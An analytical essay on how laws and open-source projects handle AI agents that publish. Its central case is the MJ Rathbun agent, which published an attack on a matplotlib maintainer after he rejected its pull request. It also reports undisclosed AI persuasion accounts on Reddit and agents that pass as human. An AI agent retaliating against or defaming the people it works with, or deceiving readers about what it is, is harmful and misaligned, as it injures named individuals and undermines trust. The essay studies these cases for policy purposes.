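Labeling a post as written by a bot takes one line of text, while identifying the operator can take months and a court order, which is probably why so many legislators have started with labels. But the case of MJ Rathbun gives reason to doubt that a label helps much, because the agent barely hid what it was. When Shambaugh closed its pull request, he pointed out that its own website described it as an OpenClaw agent. Willison found the request "clearly AI generated" and noticed the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, a motif of OpenClaw and its earlier versions. The attack itself included the complaint that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

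Readers therefore had roughly the information a disclosure law would have given them, and about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw still sided with the agent. Disclosure also helped start the dispute. Shambaugh rejected the agent's code because the issue was reserved for human contributors, a rule he could apply only because he knew the contributor was an agent. Rules like this give operators a reason to hide that they are using agents.

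A bot label protects the target of an attack only if operators use it, readers notice it, and those readers then believe the accusation less. Even then, the target may want a correction or compensation, which the label does not provide.

### California's bot law and its successors

The best-known American law on the subject took effect in California on 1 July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The main rule, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot with the intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. It applies only if the user does this to deceive that person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a purchase or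 sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

A personal attack like the February one almost certainly falls outside this law. MJ Rathbun did not pretend to be human. Even if it had, the law would not have applied, because it was trying to get a maintainer to accept free code, which involves neither a sale nor an election. The law might apply to a bot that tried to send customers to a rival restaurant by posing as a diner and accusing the owner of poisoning people, or to one that posed as a voter and smeared a candidate. Even then, an operator who had not read the post could deny that the purpose was to deceive people about its content.

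The scope was narrow because EFF had warned that a broader version of the bill, which would have required platforms to investigate reported accounts, could force anonymous human critics to prove that they were not bots.

In 2025 Assemblywoman Lori Wilson tried to widen the law. Her bill would have made bots disclose what they were before interacting with anyone and answer truthfully when asked, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). The Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August 2025, as LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records, and it does not appear to have become law. The bill would probably have covered the agent's comments on GitHub but would not have prevented them, because an agent that openly speaks as an AI already does most of what the bill required.

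Other states have also passed laws, mostly on chatbots. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* counts eleven states that had passed laws by June 2026 on AI systems designed to interact with consumers. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares several of the earlier ones. Maine's law, among the broadest, requires disclosure whenever a bot used in trade might lead a consumer to think it is human, and a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was misled. New Jersey's covers only the sale or advertising of merchandise and property. Apart from a New York law on artificial performers in advertisements, all of them appear to concern one-to-one conversations between a business's chatbot and a consumer.

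The newer laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, are stricter. Washington, Connecticut and New York require a reminder that the chatbot is not human at the start and then every three hours, though New York never requires it more than once a day, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. California lets people sue if a breach of its companion law injures them. But these laws are meant to protect people from the chatbots they talk to, and Shambaugh was the subject of a blog post, not MJ Rathbun's customer or companion.

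A second Washington law, HB 1170, sounds closer to his situation. MLex's *Washington state enacts two AI safety, disclosure laws* (2026) says it requires AI operators to inform users when AI has developed or modified content, but that duty does not obviously extend to the people the content describes. California will also require large businesses to disclose their AI chatbots from 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026), which again leaves out the hobbyist with a blog. None of these state laws clearly covers an agent that publishes an article about a stranger.

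### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes much nearer to doing so. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and three of its duties matter for agents that publish. These duties fall on what the Act calls "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority and is roughly the same as an operator.

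| Duty | Who must comply | In force since | Would it cover a hobbyist's blogging agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 | Probably, for comments and emails, but it is unclear who the provider is |
| Put a machine-readable mark on generated text | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Probably, with the same doubt |
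| Label published text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Probably not, if the project is purely personal |

The most detailed reading of these duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It lists coding agents and social media bots among the systems that must identify themselves. The disclosure must be clear and must come by the first interaction. Neither a notice in the terms of service nor a vague word such as "assistant" satisfies the duty, and a row of crustacean symbols presumably would not either.

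The deployer can leave the label off published text if two conditions hold. A person with relevant knowledge must have examined the substance, including the facts, and some person or company must hold editorial responsibility. A spell-check or a check by another AI system does not count as review. Under the guidelines, readers should also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them. In principle, AI-written news without a label should therefore have an identifiable person or organisation behind it, which would help the target of a false story more than the label would. The exception also encourages operators to read what they publish, which American libel law can discourage.

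But the Act exempts deployers who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The guidelines extend this exemption even to someone who makes deepfakes of real people and spreads them on social media. MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a social experiment and is not known to have earned anything from it, so they would probably not have had to label the blog. A regular income from the agent would have changed that. According to Conventus Law, the exemption was narrower in a May 2026 draft of the guidelines. The final guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could still adopt an interpretation close to the draft's.

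The exemption does not cover providers, but it is unclear who MJ Rathbun's provider was. Article 50 applies to free and open-source systems, but not to developers who supply only a component. OpenClaw's developers could argue that their program is a component, because it does nothing until somebody connects it to a model. The person who connects them might then count as the provider of the finished agent. A hobbyist would probably be surprised by this, and no court appears to have considered it.

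Anyone who thinks a provider or deployer has broken Article 50 can complain to the national authority that enforces it. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The money does not go to the person the agent wrote about.

### How many agents announce themselves

There is no good count of how many agents that publish content disclose that they are AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It examined public documents on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or anyone else by default that the agent is an AI. Providers of agents for businesses generally left disclosure to their customers.

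Websites can sometimes recognise an agent from technical details that human readers never see. Seven of the 30 agents had published, stable details of this kind, while six made their traffic look like an ordinary person's Chrome browser. Browser Use's developer advertised that the agent could browse "like a human". Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

These figures describe what companies documented. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may disclose in practice. The index also predates Article 50, and OpenClaw is not among the open-source systems it names. It is therefore better evidence that disclosure was not yet normal in commercial products than of what hobbyists do.

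Political campaigns often fail to disclose their use of AI too. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it. Many of those videos may have broken no law, because AI can do something as harmless as replace stock footage. Still, campaigns usually have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and an operator who plans to attack someone has even less reason than they do to add a label.

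### People who pose as bots

Human activity can also be falsely labelled as a bot's. Moltbook was supposed to be for AI agents only, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* says it contained a "huge amount of clearly human activity" presented as AI behaviour.

The best-known estimate comes from Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, the Tsinghua University study that Shambaugh cites. Li classified 54.8 per cent of 9,838 regularly posting Moltbook accounts as "human-influenced", based on the timing of their posts. That figure doesn't measure how much of Moltbook's activity came from people posing as bots. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook normally woke up on a schedule, every four hours or more, so Li measured how irregular each account's posting was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent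 that posts at regular four-hour intervals scores close to zero. Accounts above 1.0 counted as human-influenced, and the 15.3 per cent below 0.5 counted as autonomous. The other 29.9 per cent fell in between.

Irregular timing can also come from an unreliable computer or an agent with varied instructions. Li found no significant link between an account's timing and signs of human involvement in its posts, such as promotional language. When a platform shutdown forced everyone to log in again, accounts with irregular timing returned first, which offers some support for the method. But a person who tells an agent to post immediately is influencing it, and not necessarily impersonating it. The study shows that many supposedly independent agents probably had somebody prompting them, but not how many of the posts people wrote themselves.

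People certainly could have written posts that appeared under agents' names on Moltbook. Li cites an investigation which found that the site's exposed database let people post as any agent. Li also cites security researchers who counted about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents. *When Agents Talk*, a study of Moltbook from June 2026, found that people had bypassed the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns. It also compares a typical agent there to a "programmable persona", because a person writes the files that set its beliefs and manner.

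Someone who writes a vicious article and labels it as a bot's work can later claim never to have seen it, which is close to a complete defence where the victim has to prove actual malice. Neither California's bot law nor Article 50 forbids people to pass off their own words as a machine's. A court should therefore treat the label as the operator's claim and check it against the records, rather than accept it as evidence of who wrote the text.

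### Whether readers notice

Without a label, readers are poor at recognising AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI model wrote every message. Among participants who saw no label, 31 per cent thought an AI had written the message, 39 per cent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. Among those who saw an AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it. A clear label therefore convinces most readers that an AI wrote the text, at least in a survey where they are paying attention.

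From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that they were AI, which broke the forum's rules, and some claimed invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and that no user had voiced suspicion that AI was involved. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

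The persuasion figures need some caution, because the researchers did not assign the human comments at random, and nobody tested the same comments with a label saying that a bot wrote them. The experiment is still useful evidence about whether people notice bots. Regular users of a forum devoted to close argument read these comments for months and seem to have thought that people wrote them. An agent like MJ Rathbun whose operator told it to pass as human could probably do so too.

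### Whether readers discount what a bot tells them

Most people expect a label to make readers more sceptical, and Gallegos and colleagues ran an experiment to test this. They recruited Americans online in July 2024 and kept 1,601 after an attention check. Each person rated their support for one of four policies on a scale from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated it again. The policies were fairly obscure, such as research on artificially cooling the climate and letting colleges pay student athletes, so few people would have had firm views. The wording was the same for everyone, but participants were told that an "expert AI model" wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author.

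The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no measurable difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). They moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The study could have missed a small effect, but the comparison with unlabelled text makes it unlikely that the AI label removed more than about a fifth of the message's influence. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant difference in how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Among older participants, however, the message was about three points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

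Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments markedly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when they believed an AI had written them. In a third, participants thought an AI source was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. People may say they distrust AI and still be persuaded by what it writes.

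The result was different for news headlines. *Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated Are Distrusted* (Altay and Gilardi, 2023) reports two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. But the label lowered belief in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Readers apparently assumed that an AI had produced the whole story without supervision.

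The two sets of results may be compatible. Readers can weigh the reasons in a policy message for themselves, so its author hardly matters, but they have to take a headline on trust.

### Accusations against a person

No published experiment appears to have tested bot labels on accusations against a named individual. A false claim that someone has been to prison resembles a headline more than a policy argument, because few readers can check it on the spot. A label might therefore weaken such a claim more than Gallegos and colleagues' result suggests. Their AI label also included the word "expert", which probably made the message more persuasive, and MJ Rathbun had no comparable authority.

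But much of the February post was insinuation about Shambaugh's motives, and some older evidence suggests that doubts about a source protect people less against insinuation than against direct accusation. *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (Wegner et al., 1981) tested how people responded to newspaper headlines about strangers. Direct accusations had less effect when they came from a less credible newspaper, but this was less reliably true of headlines that only hinted at wrongdoing by asking a question or issuing a denial. The study tested newspapers rather than AI agents, so it is suggestive at most.

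Persuasion studies also measure average effects, so a message that moves the average reader by two points has a small effect. But a person's reputation can depend on one reader, such as an employer deding between two candidates, who may prefer the one who hasn't been accused even without believing the accusation. The experiments asked for people's views immediately, but months later a reader may remember that there was some trouble about a maintainer and forget that a bot started it.

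Some readers will be machines. Shambaugh wonders whether a chatbot reviewing his job application would "sympathize with a fellow AI". He gives no evidence that models do this, and a more ordinary danger is that a chatbot's summary would repeat the accusation and leave out where it came from. The machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires could help search tools, provided the marks survive copying and rewording. They would show where a text came from but not whether it is true, so if a maintainer used an AI model to write a rebuttal, it might carry the same mark as the attack.

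Requiring a label on every AI-written text would also have a real drawback, given Altay and Gilardi's finding about true headlines. The nurse who uses an agent to disguise her writing style would have to publish accurate claims about her hospital under a notice that makes people doubt them. Article 50 would probably not require her to use a label as long as her blog was purely personal. If she earned a regular income from it, she could leave out the label only if somebody reviewed the text and took editorial responsibility for it, and the guidelines expect that person or organisation to be publicly named.

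### What the target gains

Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that preventing harm is too high a standard, and that knowing the author was a bot helped nearly everyone who dealt with the February post. Shambaugh did not have to fear an obsessed stranger, and he could explain the attack in a sentence. Reporters covered it as a story about AI agents, which helped later readers make sense of the post.

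Under an invented human name, the same article would have looked like a quarrel between two programmers. Outsiders might have assumed both were at fault, and fewer people would have looked further. This seems to be the best argument for bot disclosure, and it is enough to justify a requirement that takes an honest operator almost no effort to meet. But the benefit depended heavily on Shambaugh, who already knew what OpenClaw was and published a rebuttal the next day. A label would mean much less to someone who had never heard of such agents.

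If an agent's attack on someone is clearly labeled as a bot's, the target has no complaint under any of these disclosure laws, because the operator has obeyed them. The label could also make a libel claim harder. ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's libel suit, and an operator could argue that nobody takes a self-declared bot's accusations as fact, though evidence that readers believed the post would weaken that argument.

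One sentence in the Commission's guidelines requires an agent to disclose not only its artificial nature but also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If that means a real name, Shambaugh would have known whom to write to without a registry or a subpoena. But Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system, so a provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislators left out. The guidelines also don't specify whether a username is enough, and MJ Rathbun's operator would presumably have supplied one.

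## How open-source projects have handled AI-generated contributions

Maintainers, often volunteers, have to decide what to do with AI-written contributions, whatever the law requires contributors to disclose. The effort of writing a patch used to limit how many they received, but a language model can now produce a plausible one in minutes. Someone still has to read and test each patch, and maintain the code for years if the project accepts it.

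Projects have written most of their AI rules to save reviewers' time. Few of the rules were designed for hostile agents like the one that attacked Shambaugh, and many are written as if a person submitted the contribution, which is a problem when an agent submitted it on its own.

### How curl ended its bug bounty

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded it and still leads its development, and in *The pressure* he puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. From April 2019 the project rewarded people who reported genuine security flaws through HackerOne, a service that manages such reports. The scheme turned up 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, according to Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

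The share of submissions that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15 per cent to below 5 per cent in 2025. This was partly because of what Stenberg calls "AI slop", long and confident reports of flaws that did not exist. In July 2025 he estimated that slop made up about 20 per cent of submissions, which is too little to explain the whole fall. He suspects that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better.

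Bad security reports take up a lot of time because curl's security team can't safely ignore them. Each one occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each, so a single false report could take up to twelve hours of work. Some of those members had only about three hours a week for curl. Pull requests were much less trouble because about 200 automated checks test each proposed change before a human needs to look at it, but no such checks exist for a written claim that curl is insecure.

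The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. It also moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. It continued to ban and publicly ridicule people who submitted slop. Stenberg had considered charging a fee to submit a report, but thought it would be awkward to run internationally and would keep out some people with genuine findings.

### What curl has done since

Reports fell at first. In his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg mentioned the drop but considered it too recent to mean much, and some slop had already reached the new inbox. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, because GitHub's system for security reports lacked features the team needed, such as the ability to publish invalid reports or label them as slop.

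The security reports sent to curl then improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how, by late April, the project was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, nearly all written with AI, and 15 to 16 per cent identified real vulnerabilities. Slop was no longer a problem, but correct reports take more work than false ones because someone has to fix the flaw and write a public warning about it. By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had told him she was worried about his hours.

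The curl project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg had announced the break about two weeks earlier in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he says the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while and that he expects to repeat it.

By October the maintainers were overloaded again. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how outsiders can take part. He accepts that open reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, and he keeps the serious ones private.

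In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. By then they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as curl's bug bounty had produced in almost seven years.

### What 281 policies contain

curl accepts help from AI as long as people take responsibility for the result. Most projects with written rules take a similar position, as Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found in a study published in September. They started with the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub, measured by how many users had starred them. They looked for AI rules in dedicated policy files, in guides for contributors, and in the files that give instructions to coding agents, then read the matches to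 remove false ones. This produced policies from 245 projects. They added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, which made 281.

Each of the three researchers classified a third of the policies on six points, including whether people may use AI for code, whether they must disclose it and who is accountable. Two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements, or 90 per cent. That is good agreement, though some of it would occur by chance where most policies give the same answer.

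Of the 281 policies, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 per cent forbid it. Only 15 policies, including those of the Zig programming language and the video downloader yt-dlp, forbid AI in every kind of contribution. Policies that permit AI usually set conditions. About two-thirds of all the policies (67.3 per cent) require a person to be closely involved, for instance by reviewing, testing and understanding the code. Nearly half (48.8 per cent) require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4 per cent make the human contributor accountable. The rest don't mention accountability.

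Projects are stricter about conversation than about code. AI-written comments and discussion are forbidden in 27.8 per cent of policies and permitted in 13.9 per cent. A maintainer who asks about a patch wants to know what the contributor thinks, and a pasted chatbot answer doesn't help with that.

These are shares of policies, not of projects. The researchers found a policy in only about one in eight of the 2,000 popular projects, so a contributor will usually find no AI rule, at least in the places the researchers looked. Less popular projects, which the study did not sample, may well have policies even less often.

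The rules are also very new. Hora and colleagues separately tracked 92 dedicated policy files from the 10,000 most popular projects. Eight dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026, and maintainers had already revised 51 per cent of them. Most of the notes attached to these changes give no reason. Among the 31 that do, the most common reasons are tighter quality control and clearer disclosure rules. Some changes loosened the rules. The NetBox project, for example, replaced a ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents.

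### Ten measures against slop

Hora and colleagues also recorded what projects threaten to do about poor AI contributions. They found 188 measures of ten kinds.

| Measure | Number | Share of the 188 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% | rqlite may close apparent slop without comment |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% | OBS Studio may ban people for low-effort submissions |
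| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | Starship prohibits OpenClaw by name |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% | Mypy closes newcomers' mostly AI-written requests |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% | Docusaurus wants large changes agreed in advance |
| Give instructions to agents | 4 | 2.1% | llama.cpp tells unsupervised agents to stay away |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% | Vitest marks suspected agents' work "maybe automated" |
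| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | Kilo Code allows three at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | PocketBase closed them to outsiders |
| Publicly denounce the user | 3 | 1.6% | Ghostty keeps a list that other projects can use |

Closing pull requests and banning users account for more than two-thirds of the measures. Maintainers could always do both, so writing them down mainly warns contributors and helps avoid later arguments.

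Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden", but their figures support this only indirectly. If each policy counts once, the 26 explicit bans make up about 9 per cent of the 281 policies. Many more policies implicitly exclude unsupervised agents by requiring a human who understands the code, but an operator or an agent might miss that implication. OpenClaw's own project welcomes AI-written pull requests and asks only that people disclose them.

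### Six organisations compared

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, June 2026) is a smaller study that looks more closely at the wording of the rules. It compares the rules of six organisations as of 7 May 2026: matplotlib, the algebra library SymPy, the compiler project LLVM, and three foundations that each support many projects (Apache, OpenInfra and the Linux Foundation). It scores each organisation from 0 to 5 on six dimensions, for a maximum of 30.

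| Dimension | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | SymPy | Apache | Linux Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maintainer workload | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

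Only LLVM and matplotlib explicitly addressed agents with no human in charge. The other four made "the contributor" responsible without considering that there might be no human contributor. The six organisations scored by far the lowest on workload. Some acknowledged that reviewers were under strain, but none limited how much anyone could submit.

In February, MJ Rathbun sent SymPy a pull request in the same week as the one to matplotlib. SymPy's policy, only weeks old, required contributors to understand and defend their code but had no clause restricting autonomous agents. One member of its mailing list pointed out that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita, the first author of the study, then proposed an amendment to restrict autonomous agents and a box for contributors to tick to confirm human checking, though an agent could also tick it. SymPy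 closed the proposal in March without adopting it, and the underlying issue was still open in May. The study names Manita as the proposer, which is relevant because it treats the missing clause as a failing.

The finding about agents is probably sound because it depends on the text of the policies, but the totals are less reliable. Apache and the Linux Foundation each get a 4 for licensing guidance, even though a 4 is supposed to mean that a rule covers autonomous agents and the paper finds that neither foundation addresses them. Adding the scores also mixes different aims. The foundations mostly wrote their guidance to avoid copyright trouble, so a low total doesn't mean they did that badly. Manita and Amari want independent coders to repeat the scoring.

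They also report that curl received submissions at roughly eight times the normal rate, with none confirmed, which differs from curl's own account. Stenberg's post on the closure gives a confirmed rate below 5 per cent, and his July 2025 post seems to describe eight reports in one week, compared with an average of about two.

### A ban, a duty to answer and a label

The projects' rules differ most in what they require of an account like MJ Rathbun's.

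matplotlib lets people use AI if they fully understand a change and can explain why it is right. It prohibits "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project", which covers opening issues and pull requests as well as commenting. Maintainers may ban offenders or report them to GitHub.

Maintainers can enforce this rule without finding the operator, because it applies to whatever the account does. They do have to recognise the account as an agent, which was easy with MJ Rathbun but would be much harder with an agent that posed as a student. The penalties also do little to stop an operator who can open another account with a new email address. GitHub's terms allow machine accounts, so a report to GitHub would need to show more than that the account is automated. A ban from the project can't affect what an agent publishes on its own website, and MJ Rathbun wrote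 its attack after matplotlib had already rejected its code.

Under LLVM's policy, the contributor is "always the author" and is fully accountable. Contributors must read and review AI-generated code before asking anyone else to, and "should be able to answer questions about their work during review". Manita and Amari take this to mean answering without the AI's help, which is partly why they give LLVM full marks for oversight. But the policy text they quote doesn't include that condition, and it would be hard to enforce because a reviewer can't tell where a typed answer came from.

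Requiring contributors to answer questions about their code works reasonably well on a person who has pasted in code they don't understand and is embarrassed to be asked about it, but it does little about an unsupervised agent. Language models are good at explaining code, and MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to answer comments itself, so an agent could meet the requirement with nobody accountable behind it. LLVM has this requirement but also prohibits autonomous agents and keeps its "good first issues" for people to learn on.

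Labels that disclose AI use do even less to identify the person responsible. In June 2023 Apache recommended that contributors who used generative AI add "Generated-by:" and the tool's name to the message that accompanies a code change. Software could later use these labels to compile a record of where code came from, which would be useful if somebody raised a copyright claim. OpenInfra made the label compulsory in 2025 and added "Assisted-By:" for cases where AI only helped. An agent can add either label automatically, so MJ Rathbun could have complied fully without giving matplotlib any person's name.

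Projects also differ on how to label AI use. Apache's Kafka project accepts "Co-Authored-By" to disclose it, RustPython forbids that label and asks for "Assisted-by", and the requests project tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags. Someone who contributes to all three could easily break a rule by accident.

A few projects address AI agents directly. llama.cpp's contributor guide, for example, tells any agent without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. Such an instruction is easy to write, but it works only if the agent reads the file and obeys it. It may work on most agents, since models generally try to follow clear instructions, but an agent whose character file tells it not to stand down is less likely to comply.

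Any of these bans may also matter in court, because an operator who sends an agent to a project that expressly prohibits agents would find it harder to show that they took reasonable care.

### The controls on GitHub

In 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers limit pull requests to collaborators (people the project has already given access) or turn them off completely. An older setting temporarily restricts comments, issues and pull requests, for example to people who have contributed before.

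The PocketBase project, which develops a small database program, has temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators, citing "recent LLM spam." Anyone else can propose a fix by opening an issue or a discussion and linking to their own copy of the code.

These controls have an advantage over any written rule because nobody has to work out whether an account is an agent. If matplotlib had limited pull requests to collaborators in February, MJ Rathbun could not have submitted its code. It could still have commented on the issue, though, and might have complained about the restriction just as it complained about the rejection. The restriction would also have shut out every newcomer, including the beginners for whom Shambaugh had written up the task.

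The curl project's problem was AI-generated security reports. When Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, listed what he wanted from a reporting system, he included limits on how often people could submit and how new their accounts could be. These limits would slow down an agent without excluding people who have one good thing to report.

### Whether any rule has worked

Neither study measures whether the projects' rules work. Hora and colleagues counted what projects wrote down and left the question of whether the measures reduce slop to future research. Manita and Amari warn that a higher score would not necessarily have prevented an incident. They suggest an experiment in which researchers send agents into test projects with weak and strong rules, then measure the agents' misbehaviour and the time maintainers spend dealing with it.

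curl's records are closer to a test, though a messy one. Reports fell after the payments stopped, which fits Stenberg's suspicion that money attracted the slop. But curl changed its reporting platform at the same time, and some people may simply not have known where to send things. Within three months the volume was double that of 2025, with no money on offer. And other open-source projects that paid bounties through HackerOne, such as Ruby and Rails, had not seen curl's surge, so the bounty can't be the whole explanation.

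The later rise in quality probably had little to do with curl's rules. When someone on social media asked what the project had changed, bagder, apparently Stenberg's account, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The Linux kernel saw a similar rise, which curl's decision about its own bounty can hardly have caused. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who says the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to about ten, and that the increase was slop. In 2026 it reached five to ten a day, and most were correct.

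The July pause is perhaps the best evidence that a restriction can reduce the number of reports. Stenberg had expected a month's worth of delayed reports when submissions reopened. In his *Daniel's week* email of 8 August 2026, he counted seven in the first week, one of which was a real vulnerability. That rate of about one a day was similar to May's, so the pause seems to have prevented some reports rather than just delaying them. Other security teams he belongs to took no break and saw no real slowdown over the summer. However, this evidence covers only one project and one week, and some of the prevented reports may have described real flaws.

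There is even less evidence on whether bans reduce the number of pull requests from agents. If a project sees fewer of them after a ban, operators may have stopped submitting them or started hiding their use of agents.

### What bans cost honest contributors

A ban on all AI use mostly affects people who admit to using it, since contributors who don't disclose it may still get their work accepted. According to research cited by Hora and colleagues, about 30 per cent of GitHub projects, and 76 per cent of new ones, were using coding agents by early 2026. A total ban therefore excludes many ordinary programmers and gives those who stay a reason to lie about using AI.

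Maintainers also make mistakes about who used AI. rqlite's maintainers may close anything that "appears to be" slop, and maintainers of the database project DuckDB may hide comments they believe AI wrote. A careful person with a stiff or wordy style could lose a contribution this way. Rules against AI in conversation put people who write in a second language at particular risk. Directus avoids this by letting people use AI to help draft and translate comments.

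A project that rejects AI-assisted work can also lose useful contributions. Stenberg rejects the advice in the title of *ignore the slop* because the reports now describe real flaws, and ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. One described one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, which a researcher at Anthropic found in September with the company's scanner. Curl might have missed it under a strict ban on AI-assisted reports.

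Supporters of bans can reply that security reports are a special case. A project has to fix a real vulnerability, whoever finds it, but it can do without most new features. A volunteer who refuses all AI-written code may lose some good patches but have enough free time to keep running the project, which is a reasonable trade. Nobody knows how many honest contributors such bans drive away, and neither study tried to count them.

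The objection is much weaker against a ban limited to unsupervised agents, like matplotlib's. A person can still read and test a useful patch and submit it under their own account, even if a model wrote it. The Stanford project DSPy instructs agents not to open pull requests and to have their user submit the work instead.

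## How communities and platforms have responded to hostile agents

Contribution rules, such as matplotlib's ban on agents, determine what a project will accept, but they help little once an agent starts publishing complaints about the people who turned it away. This happened to matplotlib's maintainers in February 2026 and to Wikipedia's editors in March. Both groups of volunteers dealt with the agent fairly well on their own site but could not control what it wrote on its blog.

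The table also includes two cases in which a site acted against an agent that had not attacked anybody.

| Case | Was the agent disclosed? | Was the operator known? | Who acted, and how fast | What was repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun, GitHub, February | Yes, on its own website | Came forward after six days but gave no name | Maintainers replied in the thread; the agent stopped after about a week | The agent apologised within hours, but the attack stayed online |
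| TomWikiAssist, Wikipedia, March | Only after an editor flagged it | Yes | Editors blocked it within days | Editors replaced at least one of its articles with a redirect; its blog posts stayed online |
| HermeneuticMind, Wikipedia, March | No | No | Editors reported and blocked it | Unknown |
| "Baby Mia", Facebook, November | Unclear; Meta suspected a hacker | Yes | Meta disabled its owner's pages | Meta restored the pages after about a week |

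### The response to the February post

The maintainers answered the attack patiently in the pull request thread that crabby-rathbun (2026) had opened on 10 February. Tim Hoffmann explained how agents add to the work of volunteer reviewers. Shambaugh told the agent that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was an inappropriate response to a closed pull request. He wrote that such an attack would normally lead to a ban, but that he would be lenient because people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other.

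The agent's quick apology doesn't mean much, because language models readily apologise when someone tells them they have behaved badly.

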